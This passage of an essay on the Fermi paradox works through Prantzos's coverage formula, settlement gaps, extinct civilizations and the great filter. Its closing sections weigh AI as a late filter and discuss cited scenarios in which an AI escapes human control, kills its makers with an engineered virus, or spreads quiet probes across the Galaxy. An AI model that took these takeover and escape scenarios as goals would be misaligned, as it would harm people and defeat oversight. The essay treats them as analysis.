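At F = 1, where Prantzos draws the boundary of the paradox, settlements cover 63% of the disc. More than a third of all planets would be unvisited, so a lack of visitors on any one of them would not be surprising. Covering 95% of the disc requires F = 3. Because F rises steeply with L, lifetimes only 30% to 45% longer are enough to reach that value, so using this stricter threshold hardly moves the boundary on a logarithmic scale. In the worked case, where F = 22, less than one part in a billion of the Galaxy stays empty. The crowding of stars towards the centre has a similarly small effect. If civilizations follow the stars, as in Prantzos's simulations, there are about 40% fewer of them per unit area around the Sun than if they were spread evenly.

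All this assumes that regions pass through each other freely. Prantzos leaves open whether a meeting between two civilizations would stop their expansion or speed it up.

### Settlements that slow down or leave gaps

Jeremiah Ostriker and Edwin Turner argued in 1986 that competition between civilizations would slow their expansion. In Prantzos's summary, their equations, which draw on theoretical ecology, leave parts of the Galaxy unoccupied for periods of about L, and Earth may be in one of these parts. *Galactic Colonization and Competition in a Young Galactic Disk* (2017) makes the same argument and presents the equations as valid for an extremely wide range of behaviour. If they are, the explanation holds even if civilizations have different motives. There must still be enough civilizations to hinder each other's expansion, so the explanation applies mainly where F is well above 1.

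Expansion might also slow down even without rivals. If settlers wander from star to star at random, as in diffusion, the radius of their region grows as the square root of time, so the volume they reach in a lifetime L grows as L^1.5. With N included, F grows as L^2.5 for small regions and as L² for flat ones. Lifetime still matters more than f_BIOTEC, but by much less than in the coral model. Prantzos objects that nobody knows what value to give the diffusion coefficient, or exactly what it would mean. The square-root law also leaves out population growth. In Newman and Sagan's main model, growth produces a front that advances at a steady speed, so F again depends on high powers of L. Wright and colleagues report that without growth, Newman and Sagan's time for settling the Galaxy rises from about 100 million years to 10 billion.

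In 1998 Geoffrey Landis proposed a model in which each new colony has a one in three chance of becoming a colonizer and otherwise never sends out ships. Wiley explains that below a critical value of this chance, every expansion ends up enclosed in a shell of colonies that send no ships. Above it, the expansion can go on forever, but similar shells close off pockets that nobody enters. In the first case L would no longer dominate, since a longer lifetime would not enlarge a region that has stopped growing. In the second, F is reduced by the share of the volume that the pockets take up.

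The pockets depend heavily on the rules of the model. According to *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014), one later version leaves pockets of up to thirty light-years and another leaves none, so it is an open question whether pockets can explain our case. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) objects that colonies in contact would notice an unexplored region and send more probes. Wiley thinks reasonable extensions change the model's behaviour completely. Hart's point about changing cultures also counts against the assumption that a colony stays at home for ever.

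Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues dropped it in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*. Their settlements die out after an average time T_s, and others can then resettle the empty worlds. They also let the stars move. This prevents a front from stalling, because drifting stars carry settlements across the Galaxy within about 300 million years, however slow the ships are. Behind the front, births and deaths of settlements balance when the settled fraction of suitable worlds is

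X = 1 − T_l / T_s

where T_l is the average time a settlement takes to launch a ship to a new target. If that takes half a settlement's lifetime, half of the suitable worlds are empty at any moment.

In some simulations, settlements survived even though T_l was longer than T_s, which should have made them disappear. They lasted in clusters of neighbouring systems that were repeatedly resettled from one another, with large empty regions between the clusters. In one such run, a typical system had an 89% chance of going a million years without settlers. This is the best argument for gaps because it doesn't depend on a permanent refusal to travel. Survival in clusters also means that Prantzos's L could be hundreds of millions of years even if individual settlements are short-lived.

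But a million years is a short time for Earth to have been left alone. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues chose that period because their simulations ran no longer. If Earth had an 89% chance of being left alone in every million years, its chance of being left alone for all 4.5 billion years of its history would be practically zero.

### Civilizations that came and went

Prantzos's calculation also leaves out civilizations that reached the Sun earlier and then died out, because it counts only those that appeared within the last L years and are still expanding. If civilizations last 100,000 years and the Galaxy is 10 billion years old, only one in 100,000 of the civilizations that have ever existed is alive now.

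Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, takes the most optimistic form of the Drake equation, in which one technological civilization appears every year. If each lasts a thousand years, only a thousand exist today, or one for every hundred million stars, so it isn't surprising that we haven't detected any. But about 10 billion would have appeared over the history of the Galaxy, at about a tenth of all stars. That total doesn't depend on the lifetime L. With Prantzos's rate of 0.1 habitable planets a year, it would be at most a billion, or ten million if f_BIOTEC is 0.01.

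The effect on the Fermi paradox is large. The last row of the table assumes an f_BIOTEC of 0.01, a lifetime of 100,000 years and a speed of 0.01c. F is 0.007, which puts this case far outside Prantzos's paradox region. But one civilization appears every thousand years, so 4.5 million have appeared since the solar system formed. Each expanded to fill a sphere 1,000 light-years in radius, or 1/3,750 of the disc, before it ended. By our arithmetic, about 1,200 of them would have reached the Sun.

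The two results agree. On average, each expansion would have occupied the Sun's neighbourhood for 25,000 years before its civilization ended. Together, the 1,200 expansions add up to 30 million years, or 0.7% of Earth's history, which is the same 0.007. The expansions would have come nearly four million years apart, so we would expect to find nobody here today. For an average of one past visit, civilizations would have to last only about 9,400 years, compared with the 360,000 needed to fill the Galaxy at one time.

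This revives the paradox only if the visitors left traces that last for millions of years and that we would have noticed by now. Crawford thinks we could not have missed a colonization of Earth, because it would have disrupted our own evolutionary history. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues disagree, at least about brief visits. They argue that a 10,000-year settlement four billion years ago would almost certainly have left no record in the rocks. Prantzos admits that nobody knows what traces to look for, and that this limits the use of his diagram.

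The intact history of life is also weaker evidence than Crawford suggests, since a native species can ask the question only on a planet that settlers did not take over. But if even one in a hundred of the 1,200 expansions had left a lasting mark in the solar system, there would be 12 marks to find. Crawford considers whether the visitors deliberately spared Earth and hid their presence. He rejects this explanation for many separate civilizations because it assumes they would all behave alike, which is known as the monocultural fallacy. He concludes that civilizations have been very rare throughout the history of the Galaxy.

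Hardly anyone has yet looked for such marks beyond Earth. Crawford proposes searching the soil of the Moon and planets for specks of unusual alloys about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Any spacefaring society would produce such debris, and starlight would push the smallest pieces into interstellar space. Some would drift into the solar system even if no ship ever came here, so a careful search could set a limit on how many spacefaring civilizations have ever existed, however briefly each one lasted.

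## Drawing conclusions about the great filter and AI

Nobody has found settlers in the solar system. If there are none, the coverage ratio F is unlikely to be much above 1, and this limits how many long-lived civilizations the Galaxy can hold. Prantzos marked the region where the paradox holds but published no such limit. We calculated the one below from his 2020 formula, assuming that civilizations expand at 0.01c for as long as they last.

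| Lifetime (L) | N if every habitable planet produces a civilization | N at which F reaches 1 | Upper limit on f_BIOTEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 10,000 | 15,000 | none |
| 1 million years | 100,000 | 46 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 10 million years | 1 million | 0.46 | 1 in 2.2 million |

If civilizations last 100,000 years, there is no limit on how many can exist at once, because the Galaxy cannot produce enough of them to fill it. If they last a million years, at most about 46 can exist at once, and if they last ten million, fewer than one can on average.

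The limit in the last row is a little too strict. In ten million years a region would grow to a radius of 100,000 light-years, far beyond the edge of the disc, and the formula counts the empty space outside. If a civilization starts near the centre and stops expanding at the edge, the limit rises from 0.46 to about 1.4. Overlapping regions also leave gaps, so the limits should be about three times higher for 95% confidence, which gives 138 civilizations at a lifetime of a million years.

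Three changes can bring a galaxy back under the limit, and Prantzos identifies them with the usual physical solutions to the paradox: civilizations are rare, short-lived or slow to expand. In the worked case of a thousand civilizations that last a million years, F is 22. It falls to 1 if f_BIOTEC is divided by 22, the lifetime is 360,000 years, or the expansion speed is 0.0025c. We can't infer from the absence of visitors which of these is true.

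Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) derive a much lower ceiling in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*. They assume that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like habitable planets, that each supports life for five billion years, and that every one produces a technological civilization. N is then L divided by 5,000, so requiring N to be at most 1 gives a maximum lifetime of 5,000 years.

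But the silence is compatible with N greater than 1. Rahvar and Rouhani's figures amount to 0.0002 habitable planets a year, 500 times fewer than the 0.1 Prantzos assumes. At his rate, requiring N to be at most 1 would limit lifetimes to ten years, and we have already used radio for longer than that. Rahvar and Rouhani accept that lifetimes between 5,000 and about 100,000 years are fully consistent with the silence, because civilizations could coexist without lasting long enough to find each other. The 100,000-year figure is the better limit, and Prantzos's formula gives a similar one, about 130,000 years, with their planet rate and their speed of 0.1c.

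### Early and late filters

The economist Robin Hanson gave the problem its best-known form in *The Great Filter* (1998), which lists nine steps from a suitable star system to an explosion of settlement across the universe. They include the first self-reproducing molecule, complex cells, sex and animals that use tools. Humanity is at the eighth. Since we see no sign that anyone has completed the ninth, at least one step must be extremely improbable, and Hanson called the whole barrier the great filter. His evidence includes the lack of visible settlement in other galaxies as well as ours, so his filter has to be far stronger than the limits in the table.

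An early filter, one that acts before a technological civilization appears, corresponds to a low f_BIOTEC. A late filter corresponds to a low L if civilizations die out, or a low v if they survive but cannot spread. Hanson points out that if travel between the stars is nearly impossible, we have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of reaching other stars.

The absence of visitors limits only the product of the two filters, which are the chance that a habitable planet produces a civilization and the chance that the civilization survives its early dangers. Suppose that the survivors last ten million years and expand at 0.01c, and that the other civilizations die out before they expand. With 0.1 new habitable planets a year, the average number of survivors is a million times this product. Since that number can be no more than about one, the product must be below about one in a million.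 If one planet in ten produces a civilization, fewer than one civilization in 100,000 survives, but if only one planet in a million does, they could all survive.

This is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes we find no trace of life on Mars. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) argued that if life had begun independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have begun millions of times across the Galaxy. The origin of life could not then be the filter, and more of the improbability would have to lie in later steps, including those still ahead of us. Fossils of a complex animal would be worse news than bacteria, because they would rule out more of the early steps as the filter. The argument requires an independent origin, so we would learn very little from microbes that had travelled between Mars and Earth on a rock.

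Radio signals are harder to interpret. Hanson thinks they would be bad news too, since they would show that reaching our stage is easy. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, think that abundant signs of technology would suggest that the filter is behind us. Both can be right, depending on the age of the transmitting civilization. Signals from a civilization as young as ours would be evidence for a high f_BIOTEC but not for a large L, while signals from one that has lasted a million years would show that survival is possible.

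Life appeared on Earth soon after the planet cooled, but this is weak evidence that life starts easily. Rahvar and Rouhani rely partly on it when they assume that every habitable planet produces a civilization. Hanson explains the problem with an example in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The person will almost always fail. In the rare cases where they succeed, the last three locks take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, so the time spent on each of them no longer shows how hard it was. Similarly, anyone who asks how life began lives on a planet where every step needed to produce them happened in time.

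### Why the importance of L does not point to a late filter

Prantzos found that F depends far more strongly on L than on f_BIOTEC. This result describes how much F changes when L changes, so it doesn't show that a short L is the likelier explanation for the silence. How likely L is to be short depends on what we know about each factor.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord use a toy example to show how much this uncertainty matters. They multiply nine factors to get the chance of a civilization at each star. If every factor is exactly 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average number of civilizations is still 100, but the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough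 to empty it.

The real factors are much more uncertain. For L, they use a range of 100 to 10 billion years, which spans eight powers of ten. For the rate at which life begins, they argue that the uncertainty spans at least 200 powers of ten. Nobody knows what volume of suitable chemicals a young planet has, or how often such chemicals produce something that can evolve. They put the chance that N is below 1 at 52% before taking the silence into account.

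They then asked how the silence should change these estimates. If there is no civilization within 59 light-years, the median fraction of planets with life falls from 0.64 to about three in a million, while the median L falls only from a million years to 450,000. They conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us, and that the silence is very weak evidence about whether we will soon die out.

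In their most dramatic result, using the absence of settlers as evidence lowers the estimated fraction of planets with life by 37 powers of ten but leaves the median L unchanged. The median could not have changed, because they assume that settlement is permanent, so L cancels out of the calculation. In Prantzos's model, short-lived civilizations never reach us, so the absence of settlers gives some information about L.

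We estimated how much the absence of settlers should raise the chance that civilizations are short-lived by putting their ranges into Prantzos's formula, with expansion at 0.01c. If life starts easily, the Galaxy stays unsettled only if civilizations last less than roughly 260,000 years. Their range for L, the lifetime of a civilization, gives this a 43% chance before we account for the absence of settlers. Civilizations this short-lived would leave the Galaxy unsettled whether or not life starts easily. Longer-lived ones would leave it unsettled only if life is rare enough, which happens a little under half the time in their model. The absence of settlers therefore roughly doubles the odds that civilizations are short-lived, raising the chance from 43% to about 62%.

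Doubling the odds is more than "very weak" evidence, but the doubling doesn't come from the high powers of L in the formula, which determine where the boundary of 260,000 years falls. The odds no more than double because life may well be rare. If biologists found that life starts easily, the absence of settlers would become very strong evidence for short-lived civilizations or slow expansion. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord accept that their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the early steps were less than seven powers of ten.

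A different argument favours a late filter much more strongly. In *SIA says AI is no big threat* (2010), Katja Grace applies the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence that favours hypotheses on which more observers are in our situation. If one planet in ten produces a civilization, there are 100,000 times as many civilizations at our stage as if one in a million does, so the rule favours the first hypothesis by that factor. Civilizations would then be common, and a late filter would have to stop nearly all of them. The rule is disputed, and Grace notes that under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, the answer depends on which observers one counts as like us.

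### AI as a late filter

Bostrom explains that a late filter must destroy virtually every civilization, not just be likely to destroy ours. Asteroids are poor candidates, since some civilizations would be lucky enough to avoid them. Collapses from which a society recovers don't count either, because a delay of a few thousand years is short on the timescale of the Galaxy. He thinks the best candidate is a technology that almost every civilization discovers and that destroys nearly all of those that do.

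In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposes that AI is this technology. He argues that AI develops much faster than the ability to live on several planets. A civilization spread over several worlds could lose one to an AI disaster and learn from it, but one confined to a single planet could lose everything. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence within decades, while a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere may take centuries. AI has advanced very quickly since he wrote the paper, and as of late 2026 nobody lives on another planet.

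Garrett gets an L of 100 to 200 years from this race. He takes the rate of 0.1 habitable planets a year from Prantzos's 2020 paper and sets the product of the biological factors at 0.1, a value he calls optimistic. N is then 0.01 × L, or one to two civilizations in the Galaxy. He notes that this is consistent with the failure of radio searches, which can cover only a small part of the sky at a time.

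Garrett's value of L is consistent with the silence, but so are far longer lifetimes. He assumes this value because of how he expects AI and space travel to develop, and does not derive it from the silence. Even if every habitable planet produced a civilization and all of them expanded at 0.1c, the absence of visitors would be consistent with any lifetime below about 20,000 years. With Garrett's own biological factors and a speed of 0.01c, it would be consistent with any lifetime up to about 200,000 years, a thousand times his upper figure.

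Radio silence is also weak evidence for a filter that acts within a few centuries. If civilizations lasted 20,000 years, his formula would give 200 of them, but the chance that even one was within 500 light-years of us would be less than 1%. Garrett also cites the absence of civilizations that harness whole stars or galaxies, and says it reinforces the idea of such a filter. That absence would fit equally well with a filter that acts after 10,000 years, or one that prevents life from starting.

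If biology is as easy as Garrett supposes, with one habitable planet in ten producing a civilization, the limit of one in a million also means that AI (or something else) must stop at least 99,999 out of every 100,000 civilizations from becoming long-lived and expanding. If biology is harder, as he says many biologists believe, fewer civilizations arise and AI would need to stop a smaller share of them.

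### If the AI outlives its makers

The main objection to AI as a filter is that an AI that destroys its makers survives them. Grace put the argument most clearly. If an AI escaped human control and reshaped the reachable universe for its own goals, our star would have passed the entire great filter. If this had happened anywhere near us before, we would see the results. So if such an AI is in our future, the whole filter must be in our past. In *Beware future filters* (2010), Hanson credits Grace with the point and removes powerful hostile AI from the list of possible future filters. Bostrom had included it in his own list two years earlier.

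Prantzos counts a civilization's colonies as part of it, and there is no reason to treat machines that take over from their makers differently. The civilization's lifetime, L, then continues under the machines, and its expansion speed, v, may rise, since machines need no air or food and can wait thousands of years. Garrett himself says that a civilization of machines would be especially well adapted to exploring space. For this reason, Wilman and colleagues call the consequences of AI for the great filter "less clear-cut", though they accept that it may threaten humanity. AI can be a late filter only if it perishes along with its makers or does not spread into space.

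None of this means AI is safe. The forum post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") describes a universe in which intelligent life almost never arises and, when it does, has only a one in ten chance of safely getting through the arrival of powerful AI. The sky would be just as empty in that universe, so we can't infer from an empty sky whether an AI that expands would spare the people who built it.

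Garrett answers the objection by arguing that rival groups will use AI as a weapon before it can survive without people, and that its speed could turn a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and AI. This avoids the objection, but the war's effects would have to be permanent, and such wars would have to happen almost everywhere. If a few thousand people survived and rebuilt, the civilization would get another chance. His other scenario, in which a superintelligent AI kills its makers with an engineered virus, doesn't avoid the objection unless the AI later dies too.

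The astronomer Sergey Popov suggested in May 2026 that AI might not expand into the Galaxy. According to the summary in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), he argues that civilizations hand their most complex decisions to AI, and that a rational AI sees no point in settling the Galaxy if the motive is mainly prestige or romance. This is better than most explanations based on motives, because the same cause could act on every civilization. But rationality doesn't determine an AI's goals, so a rational AI could still have other reasons to expand.

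Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher, argues that many goals would justify at least some expansion, such as keeping a backup in case of disaster. A civilization with automated industry in space would also need relatively few resources to expand. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 0.01c has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on one square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. Even a slight interest in its long-term survival would give an AI enough reason to use that much energy, and a single such AI could spread probes across the Galaxy. Ivliev concludes that old civilizations with this kind of industry probably never arose within reach of us.

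His case against Popov is stronger than this conclusion. Ivliev expects the probes to be small, quiet and often dormant, so we could easily have missed them. That also weakens Grace's objection, which assumes that an expanding AI would transform everything it reached. The stars and planets around us look natural, which is good evidence that no AI has rebuilt them but only weak evidence against a 10-kilogram probe lying on an asteroid.
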